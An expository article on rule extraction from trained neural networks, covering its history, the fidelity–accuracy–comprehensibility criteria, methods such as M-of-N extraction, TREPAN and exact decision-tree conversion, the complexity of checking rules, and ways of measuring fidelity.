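# Rule extraction from trained networks: fidelity, comprehensibility and the use of rules too large to read

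## What rule extraction is and what it was meant to achieve

Rule extraction means building an explicit symbolic description that imitates a trained system, usually a neural network. The description can be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite-state machine, and in any of these forms it is called a rule set. A neural network learns a task from examples and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers. Alexander and Mozer describe extraction as converting these continuous values into discrete symbols, which can explain the network's behavior and make what it learned easier to reuse on other problems. Work on rule extraction began in the late 1980s.

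Researchers want rules that give the same answers as the network and that people can read. *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* calls this the "dual goal" of every extraction algorithm. The two aims conflict. In 1988, Saito and Nakano extracted rules from a medical diagnosis network. They limited each rule to at most four conditions but still got over 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs (Towell and Shavlik, 1993, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*). A tighter limit would have shortened the list but probably made the rules match the network less closely.

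### What a trained network computes

The simplest kind of network, a feedforward network, consists of units arranged in layers. The input layer holds a case written as numbers: gauge readings, say, or the letters of a DNA sequence. Every unit in the later layers multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold called the bias. It then squeezes the result through an activation function. In Towell and Shavlik's networks the activation of unit *i* is

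$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\left(\sum_j w_{ij} a_j - \theta_i\right)}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from unit *j*, $\theta_i$ is the bias and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. If the weighted sum comfortably exceeds the bias, the activation is close to 1; if it falls well short, close to 0. The last layer gives the answer. Between input and output there are usually one or more layers of "hidden" units, whose activations nobody outside the network normally looks at.

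During training, an algorithm runs through examples with known answers and adjusts each weight a little at a time to reduce the network's error. Nobody chooses the weights, and the procedure does not assign a meaning to any hidden unit.

A single unit is sometimes easy to decode. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit Z with seven on-or-off inputs and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights of about 6.1, and those from B, D, E and G about 1.1. Any two heavy links contribute 12.2, which exceeds the bias, but one heavy link plus all four light ones contributes only 10.5. The light inputs therefore never make a difference, and Z is on exactly when at least two of A, C and F are on.

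Most weights are harder to interpret, even in tiny networks. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, trained a network to find faults in an imaginary lemonade plant. The network has eight gauges as inputs (+1 for a problem, −1 for a normal reading), nine possible diagnoses as outputs and no hidden units. The diagnosis with the highest weighted sum wins. In the published table of weights, the row for "system functions correctly" has a constant of 7 followed by −3, −3, −3, 1, −3, −7, −7 and −1. The only positive weight belongs to the gauge for power to the lemon squeezer, so a fault on that gauge counts slightly *in favor* of the verdict that all is well. No engineer would give that as a reason, and the weight makes sense only in comparison with those in the other eight rows.

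Gallant also points out that the network will diagnose a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fit the pattern of a hydrogen failure. This behavior is sensible, since the two gauges are wrong 15% and 25% of the time, but a reader of the table could discover it only by doing the arithmetic. The network that Towell and Shavlik trained to recognize a type of DNA sequence has about 3,000 links and also has hidden units.

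### The forms a rule set can take

Four forms account for most of the literature. An example of each:

- If-then rule: if x₁ and x₅ are true and x₂ is false, then class 1.
- M-of-N rule: if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold, then A.
- Decision tree (for the lemonade plant, when the taste is normal): is the temperature reading faulty? If not, the plant is working. If so, is the refrigerator's power reading faulty too? If so, suspect the power line; if not, the refrigerator.
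- Finite-state machine: start in state 1; each *a* switches to the other state, each *b* changes nothing; accept the string if it ends in state 1.

The M-of-N rule is a shorthand. Written as ordinary if-then rules, the example above becomes four rules of three conditions each, and the difference in length grows quickly. Towell and Shavlik cite a standard test problem in which a case belongs to the class when exactly two of six conditions hold. This takes 15 if-then rules of six conditions each, or one rule with two M-of-N clauses. The length of a rule set therefore depends partly on the language it is written in, and a large number of rules doesn't by itself mean that the network is doing something complicated.

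Finite-state machines are extracted from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The machine in the example accepts exactly the strings with an even number of *a*'s. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) covers only this kind of extraction. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also lists fuzzy rules ("if X is high and Y is low") and oblique rules, whose conditions are inequalities over weighted sums of inputs.

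### From expert systems to a field

The original motive for rule extraction was to make expert systems easier to build, and it had little to do with understanding networks. Many AI programs in the 1980s were expert systems, which reasoned from rules that engineers had obtained from human specialists. Obtaining the rules was the slow and expensive part, so Gallant instead trained a network on examples and used it as the knowledge base. He found it amusing that his program, MACIE, could still justify its conclusions to a user with if-then rules, even though its knowledge base contained none.

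A small example in the 1987 paper shows how such rules are derived. There are three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three yes-or-no inputs, of which only the second is known (it is true). The weighted sums so far are 1, −3 and 4. The two unknown inputs can shift G2 relative to G3 by at most 2, too little to close the gap of 7, so the program rules out G2. It then prompts for the third input and concludes G1 if the answer is yes and G3 if it is no, without needing the first input. This gives the rule that if inputs 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion is G1. Later methods that read weights also search for a few conditions that determine a unit's output regardless of the remaining inputs.

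Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) traces the field to Gallant's routine, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988.

Towell and Shavlik used extraction for a different purpose in the early 1990s. They started from rules that specialists already had, translated them into a network, trained the network on examples and then extracted the corrected rules. One of their test problems was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA at which the expression of a gene begins. The initial rules, which they assembled from the biological literature, classified none of 106 sequences as promoters, though half of them were. After training, their method reduced the network to nine rules. These were much easier to study than the network's 3,000 links, though Towell and Shavlik conceded that they were "somewhat murky", since several were weighted sums rather than plain conditions.

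By 1995 there were enough rule extraction methods that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced a scheme for classifying and judging them, which later authors have mostly kept. They argued that trained networks might never realize their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Interest fell after the 1990s. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on feedforward networks, suggest that this was because neural networks themselves had gone out of favor, and they see a recent revival as interpretability has become a concern again. Some of the new work tries to avoid a separate extraction step. AIhub's *Tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) presents a network whose design allows it to be translated directly into logic.

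### Four criteria and three families

Andrews and his colleagues judged the quality of a rule set on four counts.

Fidelity is how well the rule set mimics the network, usually measured as the share of test cases on which the two give the same output. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rule set gets right. The two are easy to confuse when a network is very good at its task, because agreeing with the network then almost always means being right. If a network is right on 90 cases out of 100, a rule set that copies it perfectly has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A rule set with an accuracy of 95% must disagree with the network on at least five of those cases, so its fidelity can't exceed 95%.

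Consistency concerns how much the extracted rules change when training is repeated. Zhou requires rule sets from different training sessions to classify the test cases alike. Jacobsson's version seems stricter, requiring different networks trained on the same task to yield equivalent rules. Under either definition, a low score is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the task from the rules, because rules from another network might support different conclusions. The extraction method may not be at fault, since the networks themselves may differ.

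Comprehensibility is the least precisely defined of the four criteria. In practice, researchers count the rules and the conditions in each rule, and treat lower counts as better. Size is only a proxy, since a short rule set can still be hard to understand. Towell and Shavlik called understandability an ill-defined concept and looked at individual rules as well as totals.

The survey also divided the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Decompositional extraction finds a rule for when each hidden and output unit switches on, then combines these rules into larger ones that relate inputs to outputs. Gallant's arithmetic and the decoding of unit Z are both similar to this method. It needs access to the weights, and it usually assumes that every unit is either nearly on or nearly off. It also produces rules about hidden units, which have no names. Towell and Shavlik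 could label theirs because they had built the network from named rules, but they had to assume that training didn't change what the units stood for.

Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box. The algorithm feeds it inputs, records the outputs and learns rules from the pairs. TREPAN, a well-known example by Craven and Shavlik, queries a network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. Because such a method doesn't use the network's weights, it works in principle on any system that produces outputs from inputs. However, the rules it learns depend on which inputs the algorithm tries.

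Eclectic methods combine the two, examining the units but producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs. In 1998 Tickle and colleagues added a "compositional" category for recurrent networks, where most algorithms analyze the hidden units together as a single state rather than one at a time.

### What the rules are for

Jacobsson distinguishes four purposes of rule extraction. The first is to learn about the domain, using the network only as a tool for finding patterns in data. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules partly served this purpose. The biologists' rules included conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, but the extracted rules dropped them, as did the rules from a system that involved no network. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than the biological hypothesis implied.

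A second purpose is to explain the network itself. A third is to verify it against requirements, as engineers test software, so that people can use networks where failure is dangerous. The owner of the lemonade plant might want to know whether the system can ever report normal operation while both hydrogen gauges show a fault. The fourth is to find a network's errors, and the circumstances in which they occur, in order to build a better network.

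Which criterion matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn about DNA should prefer the most accurate rules available, ideally ones that correct the network's mistakes. For the other three purposes, Jacobsson thinks fidelity is likely to matter more. On one of their two DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik obtained rules that outperformed their network. Such rules would be misleading as a test of the network, because they leave out some of the mistakes the tester is looking for. Zhou goes further than Jacobsson and would drop fidelity as a criterion when the aim is to learn about the subject, and accuracy when the aim is to understand the network.

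Whether rules need to be comprehensible depends on their use. An explanation for a doctor or a loan applicant has to be readable. But the question about the hydrogen gauges has a yes-or-no answer, which a computer could look for in a rule set of any length, and Jacobsson argues that for this reason a rule set nobody can read may still be useful. Such a check requires fidelity, especially on the rare cases that the question is about.

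## How rules are extracted from a feedforward network, and why they multiply

A single unit is enough to show how strongly the rule language affects the length of a rule set. Suppose a unit has five yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2.5. It is on whenever three or more inputs are true, so one M-of-N rule describes it completely: at least 3 of the 5. A plain if-then rule can only list conditions that must all hold. Two true inputs don't guarantee that the unit is on, so each plain rule has to list three, and every possible trio needs its own rule. That makes

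$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

rules. For a unit with 21 such inputs and a threshold of 10.5, the M-of-N rule is still one line ("at least 11 of the 21"), while the plain version takes $\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$ rules of 11 conditions each.

Both versions match the unit on every input, so their fidelity is 100%. A better algorithm can't shorten the plain list. A rule that covered two different sets of 11 true inputs would also fire when only the inputs common to both sets were true, and there are at most ten of those, too few to activate the unit. A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs 20 leaves for the small unit and 705,432 for the large one, but a finite-state machine that reads the 21 inputs in turn and counts the true ones needs only 12 states.

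Many early extraction methods nevertheless looked for plain rules, and the search alone was difficult because there were so many candidates. Craven (1996) counts them in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. With *n* yes-or-no inputs, $3^n$ plain rules are possible, since a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. For a single unit the number falls to $2^n$, because the sign of each weight determines whether a true or a false input helps to switch the unit on. With 21 inputs, that is about 10.5 billion rules in general and 2.1 million for a single unit.

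### Reading the weights: the M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik compared their decompositional method with a direct search for plain rules, which they called SUBSET. For each hidden and output unit, SUBSET searches for sets of positive links whose combined weight exceeds the bias. For each such set, it then searches for sets of negative links heavy enough to switch the unit off again, and writes a rule that excludes them. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional link, so the program needs a cap on how many it collects. With caps that kept the list to a manageable length, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter problem. Matching the network more closely would have taken many more rules. Towell and Shavlik noticed that groups of these rules were often a single M-of-N rule written out in full, so they designed a method that searches for M-of-N rules from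 the start.

The M-of-N method also works on one unit at a time. It sorts the incoming links into clusters of similar weight, repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other. It then gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight, which makes those links interchangeable, so only the number that are on matters. A unit with 21 weights close to 1 ends up with one cluster. A unit whose weights vary evenly over a wide range ends up with many small clusters and a longer rule. Towell and Shavlik's networks started out as translated rules, so their weights were clustered before training and mostly stayed that way. For ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik had to change the training procedure to encourage clustering.

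The third step removes clusters that make no difference. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to identify them, as it was for the four light links of unit Z. As a rougher test, the method also runs the training examples through the network, sets each cluster's contribution to zero in turn, and deletes any cluster whose absence never switches the unit on or off. This shortens the rules, but it also deletes clusters that matter only for inputs missing from the training data.

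All this can shift the point at which the unit switches on, so the fourth step retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed. The fifth writes each unit as a single inequality. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples says that A holds if

$$5.1 \times \#\{B, C, D, E\} + 3.5 \times \#\{X, Y, Z\} > 10$$

where # stands for the number of true conditions in the set. The last step turns the inequality into counts. Two conditions from the first set are enough, as are one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. That makes three rules, against 19 in plain form. A third cluster would add more combinations, and if the rewriting would take more than five rules, the method keeps the inequality. This is presumably why several of the promoter rules were weighted sums. The list stays short, but the individual rules are harder to read.

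The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. Alexander and Mozer found another efficient method, which compares a unit's weights with templates that each correspond to a symbolic rule and picks the template that fits best. According to Craven, finding the best M-of-N rule for a unit with *n* inputs requires a number of templates proportional to only $n^2$. However, a template that is close to the unit's weights may still give a different output from the unit on some inputs.

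All of these methods produce rules that describe units one by one, so the number of rules rises with the size of the network. Craven objects that this happens even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated, since large networks often spread one useful feature over many hidden units. He also doubts the assumption that every unit is nearly on or nearly off, because hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between.

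### Querying the network: TREPAN

TREPAN avoids these assumptions by ignoring the weights. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that TREPAN isn't limited to the available examples and can generate as many new inputs as it needs.

TREPAN starts by labeling every training example with the network's answer, right or wrong. It then grows a tree from a single leaf by replacing leaves with tests. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data because each test divides the examples among its branches, leaving very few near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates additional inputs at each node until the node has a minimum number of examples (1,000 in the 1995 experiments). The new inputs must satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. For example, if a node lies below "x₁ is true"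 and "at least 1 of {x₂, x₃}", TREPAN generates only inputs for which both hold.

Within these limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value from its distribution in the training data. Craven chose this over uniform sampling because he expected that in many domains no concise tree would match the network everywhere. The tree should then be most faithful where real cases are most likely to occur. But TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate combinations of values that never occur in real data. It reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions at nodes where the local examples differ significantly from those higher in the tree.

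To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition with the highest information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer, measured in bits. It then tries to improve the test by adding one condition at a time, either leaving M as it is or raising it by one, and keeps the two best candidates at each stage. The five-input unit shows how this can work. If all 32 combinations of inputs are equally common, the gain develops as follows:

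| Test | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.10 |
| 2 of {x₁, x₂} | 0.15 |
| 2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 0.30 |
| 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄} | 0.42 |
| 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅} | 1.00 |

The last test removes all uncertainty, so the tree is complete with one test and two leaves. This kind of search can still miss a good test if none of the intermediate steps looks promising. TREPAN also bans any feature from appearing in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because generating inputs that satisfy several overlapping tests can be very hard. As a result, some networks will need a larger tree.

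Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node *N* has the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A leaf that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.03. A leaf that only 5% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.025 and has to wait, although the tree does no better than a coin toss there.

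Two criteria stop the tree from growing. The first makes a node a leaf if the network gives the same output for every input in a sufficiently large sample. Craven calculates the necessary size as $z^2(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, where ε is the share of exceptions he is willing to tolerate and *z* depends on the confidence required. For 95% confidence that exceptions make up no more than 5%, 52 identical outputs are enough. If the network gave a different output for one input in 100, a sample of 52 would contain no such input about 59% of the time. The second criterion is a limit, set by the user, on the number of tests in the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik used 15. A TREPAN tree therefore can't exceed the size the user chose, and if the network is too complicated for a tree of that size, fidelity is lower. Craven considered this limit an advantage over the earlier methods he reviewed, none of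 which gave the user a controlled way to trade size against fidelity.

### Converting the whole network

A third group of methods produces rules with perfect fidelity, however large the rule set becomes. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, convert a network into a list of plain rules that gives the same answer on every possible input. The method takes only categorical inputs, such as color or size, and is designed for units that use the now-standard activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum. For any given pattern of which units output zero and which output their sums, the network's output before the final squashing step is a weighted sum of its inputs. NN2Rules determines which inputs produce each pattern.

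The example network has two hidden units and judges whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The first step, LINRULE, deals with units that read the inputs directly. It picks feature values one after another until the total guarantees that the unit is on or off, whatever the remaining features are. If the tomato is yellow, for instance, the first hidden unit outputs 0 for every size. If it is red, the unit outputs 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The second step, NEURONRULE, deals with units further up. It combines the rules for the units below, adds up their weighted sums within each combination, and applies LINRULE to the result. This gives two rules for ripeness, "red and medium" and "red and big". Most people would write a single rule, "red and not small", but the rule language cannot express it.

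The number of rules can grow exponentially when the rules for separate units are combined. If each of *p* units has *n* rules, there are $n^p$ combinations, so six units with ten rules each give a million. Lal and Mithal avoid this by listing the features in the same fixed order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and the program can merge two sorted lists in a single pass, producing at most 2*n* rules.

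The fixed order breaks rules into fragments, a drawback they acknowledge, because a rule can mention the fifth feature only after it has specified the first four. One of their data sets, on personal incomes, has nine features with between two and 14 possible values. If only the two-valued feature at the end of the order mattered, NN2Rules would need 54,432 rules to express what one rule could. Their actual lists ran from 182 to 12,802 rules, for networks with nine hidden units.

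Other methods, which can handle numerical inputs, convert the network into a decision tree. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, give the tree one level for each hidden unit, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". Each path stands for one pattern of active units, and its leaf holds the weighted sum that the network computes under that pattern. Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of paths, but many of them are impossible. In a network for exclusive-or (exactly one of two inputs is true), one hidden unit might be on when x₁ exceeds x₂ and the other when x₂ exceeds x₁. The tree has four paths, but no input can follow the one on which both units are on.

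Deleting the contradictory paths helps most when there are few inputs. Five units that read two numerical inputs correspond to five straight lines across a plane. The lines divide it into at most 16 regions, so at least half of the 32 on-off patterns can't occur. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of five units each, for which a full tree has 1,024 paths. Removing contradictory paths and pruning the trees left an average of about 10 to 282 rules, depending on the problem, and these still agreed with the networks on every test case.

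The number of rules understates how hard these trees are to read, though. Each rule had about nine to 11 conditions, and each condition was an inequality over a weighted sum that could include every input. In effect, such a rule set is the network's own arithmetic sorted into cases. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and make it faster, but they concede that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to the output, rather than asking people to read it. Even for this use, they expect the trees' size to be a problem with more complex networks and data, such as images.

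### Depth and continuous inputs

A program can remove the nameless hidden units from decompositional rules by replacing each one with the conditions that switch it on. Lal and Mithal describe DeepRED as an adaptation of an older method to deep networks. It learns decision trees that link the units of each layer to the layer before, then merges them until only the inputs are left. REM-D, a later method, also merges layer by layer.

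A small extension of the five-input unit shows what merging can do. Take five hidden units, each with its own five inputs and each on when at least three of them are true, and an output unit that is on when at least three of the hidden units are. Six M-of-N rules describe this network. Plain rules that lead directly from the 25 inputs to the output have to cover every trio of hidden units, and every way of switching on each member of the trio:

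$$10 \times 10^3 = 10{,}000$$

Each of these rules has nine conditions. With one more layer of the same kind, the network has 125 inputs, and describing it takes 31 M-of-N rules or ten trillion plain ones. Real networks are less extreme, because hidden units share inputs and many of the merged rules contradict or repeat one another. A program can delete those rules, but it may have to generate a very large number of them first.

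Continuous inputs cause a different problem, because a finite list of plain rules may not be able to describe the network exactly. With yes-or-no inputs such a list always exists, even if it has to cover every case separately. Suppose a unit is on when x₁ + x₂ > 1, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A plain rule can only compare one input at a time with a fixed value ("x₁ > 0.4 and x₂ > 0.7"), so the rules approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. If all inputs are equally likely, it takes about 25 rules to agree with the unit 99% of the time and about 250 to reach 99.9%, and no finite number reaches 100%. With a third input, the staircase runs in two directions and the number of steps is roughly squared. This is why Craven warns that a complete tree may be impossible to attain for some networks, and why Nguyen and colleagues resort to weighted sums, which can describe the diagonal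 in one line.

NN2Rules avoids the difficulty because Lal and Mithal divided each numerical feature into three ranges before training, so the networks never receive the original numbers. Finer ranges would lose less information but leave more combinations to cover. Nine features have 19,683 combinations with three ranges each, and a billion with ten.

The shape of the activation function matters for the same reason. The exact tree conversions require each unit to have few linear pieces (a ReLU has two). Monke and colleagues can approximate a smooth curve, such as the one in Towell and Shavlik's networks, with many short linear pieces, but each hidden unit then needs as many branches as it has pieces. They consider this impractical for building a tree.

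### How hard the computation is

The 352,716 rules for the 21-input unit are easy to generate, and the problem is their number. Networks with several layers can also pose the opposite problem, where a rule is short but checking whether it is true takes a very long time.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking a rule of the form "if the input has this property, the output has that one" is co-NP-complete, both for networks of ReLUs and for networks of simple on-off units. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result covers plain rules, M-of-N rules and rules with weighted sums.

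The proof uses 3SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Wurm shows how to build a ReLU network of modest size, with one input for each variable, whose output reaches 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy all the clauses. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true only if no assignment satisfies them all. Any program that could check rules quickly for all networks could then also solve 3SAT quickly.

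He also shows why counterexamples are easy to confirm. Once we know which units are on, only a set of linear inequalities remains, which a computer can solve efficiently. The exact decision trees rely on the same fact. Each path is easy to handle by itself, and the difficulty comes from the number of paths.

Finding the shortest rule set is at least as hard. If no assignment satisfies the clauses, the shortest list of rules for when the output reaches 1 is empty, so a program that always found the shortest list would also solve 3SAT. The usual reference for such hardness results is Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996), which is generally credited with showing that it is NP-hard to find the shortest set of plain rules equivalent to a trained network.

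This difficulty can lengthen rule sets. Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Sebastian Thrun had published a method for checking rules against a network in 1995. According to Craven, the method lets the inputs vary within the limits set by the rule and calculates how high or low each unit's activation could go. If the output always stays on the right side of the threshold, the rule is valid. The method treats the hidden units in a layer as if they varied independently, which keeps the calculation manageable but makes the computed ranges too wide. It therefore never accepts a false rule but fails to confirm some true ones, particularly general ones. An extraction program that depends on it has to use narrower rules, and so needs more of them to cover the same inputs. TREPAN avoids the problem because it never checks rules. It only runs the network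 on one input at a time, which takes little computation but can provide only statistical assurance, not proof.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that NP-hard problems in machine learning are not necessarily intractable in practice. Since the early 2000s, better algorithms and hardware have made the best general-purpose solvers for one large class of such problems, mixed-integer linear programs, between a thousand and a million times faster. Checking a rule against a ReLU network can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, with one yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be either on or off. How long the check takes depends on the network and the rule. The more units the rule's conditions force on or off, the fewer patterns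 the solver has to search.

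## How fidelity is measured

Zhou turns the definitions of fidelity and accuracy into two parallel formulas. He writes $f_N(x)$ for the network's answer to input $x$, $f_R(x)$ for the rules' answer and $h(x)$ for the correct one. For a test set $X$, the fidelity and accuracy of the rules are

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

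where the probability is simply the share of test inputs on which the two answers differ. The first formula doesn't contain $h(x)$, so a tester can measure fidelity on inputs whose correct answer nobody knows, including artificial ones.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use the same formula for fidelity and define consistency similarly, as the share of test inputs on which the trees from all training sessions agree. An input doesn't count if even one tree disagrees, so adding sessions can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

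When the outputs are numbers rather than classes, exact agreement is too strict a standard, so fidelity is usually measured as an average error. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024), for example, reports the mean squared difference between the rules' predictions and the ensemble's.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

When the network gets a test input wrong, rules that repeat the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. (With more than two classes, rules can also give a different wrong answer and lose both.) Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. An algorithm he had published with colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and the reverse under another. The standard criteria did not determine which configuration was better.

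A two-class example shows how far the two measures can diverge. If a network is 95% accurate and the rules are 97% faithful, the rules disagree with the network on 3% of inputs. With only two classes, each disagreement either corrects an error or introduces one. Let $e$ be the share of all inputs on which the rules correct the network. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the rules} = 0.95 - 0.03 + 2e$$

and since $e$ lies between 0 and 0.03, the accuracy lies between 92% and 98%. If the disagreements had nothing to do with the network's errors, only one in 20 would be a correction, and the accuracy would be 92.3%. To outperform the network, the rules need more than half of their disagreements to be corrections. This does happen. Zhou cites six papers in which extracted rules generalized better than the network, perhaps because simple rules can't reproduce a network's more idiosyncratic mistakes.

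Equal accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. If the network and the rules are both 95% accurate, they may make the same errors or entirely different ones, so fidelity could be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

Because of this conflict, Zhou would drop one of the two criteria, depending on what the rules are for. If the rules are meant to replace the network, he would drop fidelity, since the network was only a tool for obtaining accurate and readable rules. If they are meant to explain the network, he would keep fidelity and drop the other criterion.

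I think the distinction is right for judging finished rules, but fidelity can still be useful while an algorithm is building a replacement. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) explain in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* that a well-trained network may have smoothed out irregularities in the data, which would make its answers better to train on than the original labels. They cite experiments in which trees trained on a network's answers were often more accurate than trees that standard algorithms built directly from the data.

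### When one answer dominates

Suppose a network screens payments for fraud and flags 2% of them. A rule set that never flags anything agrees with the network on the other 98%, so its fidelity is 98%, even though it captures nothing of what the network learned.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would have occurred by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

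Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the same as fidelity, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the rules and the network gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rule that never flags has an expected agreement of 98%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

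A second rule set also flags 2% of payments, but the network flags only half of these. The rules also miss 1% of all payments, which only the network flags, so their fidelity is again 98%. The expected agreement is $0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.9608$, which gives a kappa of 0.49. If the network and the rules had each flagged half of all payments, a fidelity of 98% would have given a kappa of 0.96.

The fidelity needed to reach a given kappa therefore depends on the task. To reach 0.8, rules need a fidelity of 90% if both answers are equally common, but 99.2% if the rules and the network each flag 2% of cases. Kappa is still a single number that treats a missed flag and a false one alike. A tester who cares about the payments the network flags can report what share of them the rules also flag, which is 0% for the first rule set and 50% for the second.

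Class imbalance is common in benchmarks. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 classification data sets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. In ten of them, more than 70% of cases belonged to a single class, and in one the share was 93%. The researchers point out that 85% agreement on such a data set is much less informative than 85% on one with ten equally common classes.

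### Which inputs to test on

Fidelity is always measured on a particular set of inputs. The least informative set is the one the algorithm used to build the rules, because it fitted the rules to the network's answers on those cases. Johansson and colleagues warn that high fidelity on training data may not carry over to new data, so researchers normally hold some cases back for testing.

Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so the fidelity score may not apply elsewhere. Suppose the rules always match the network except in one region of the input space, where they match it half the time. If 1% of test cases fall in that region, fidelity is 99.5%. In a new population with 20% of cases in the region, the same rules and network would have a fidelity of 90%.

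Testing on uniformly generated inputs avoids this dependence on one population, but most of those inputs may never occur in practice. The better choice depends on the use. Someone explaining decisions about ordinary applicants needs high fidelity on those applicants, whereas a safety engineer may care most about unusual inputs. A sample of ordinary cases may contain few or no unusual inputs, which limits what anyone can infer about the network from a high score. Even in the payments example, a test set of 500 would contain only about ten flagged payments.

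### Guarantees and local estimates

An average also doesn't show whether the rules match the network on a particular input. *Rule extraction with guaranteed fidelity* (Johansson et al., 2014) addresses part of this problem with a technique called conformal prediction. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement, say 5%. The program takes a set of calibration inputs not used to build the tree and scores how badly the network's answer to each one fits the tree. One possible score is 1 minus the probability that the tree assigns to that answer. The program then finds a cutoff that about 95% of these scores stay below.

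For a new input, the program outputs every class whose score is below the cutoff. This set will include the network's answer at least 95% of the time, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs. The guarantee holds even for a poor tree, but on a two-class task the program will then often output both classes, which always includes the network's answer. The number of single-class outputs therefore matters as much as the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so disagreements may still cluster in one region.

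Johansson and colleagues (2022) use a related technique, Venn-Abers calibration, to estimate the fidelity of each leaf of a tree. The share of a leaf's training inputs on which the network and the leaf agree is a rough estimate, but it tends to be too high because the algorithm chose the tree's tests to fit those inputs. The new method therefore reserves a third of the training data for calibration. It adds each new input to the calibration set twice, first with the network's answer set to 0, then to 1. Each time, it fits a curve relating the tree's scores to the network's answers and reads off a probability for the new input. The two probabilities form an interval, which is narrow when many calibration inputs have similar scores, because adding one more then makes little difference.

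In tests on 25 two-class data sets, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 88% of test inputs, with or without calibration. Calibration therefore didn't improve fidelity, but it made the estimates of fidelity much more accurate. Without it, the estimates were too high by six percentage points on average, and by 19 points on one data set of sonar readings. With it, the average error was below one point.

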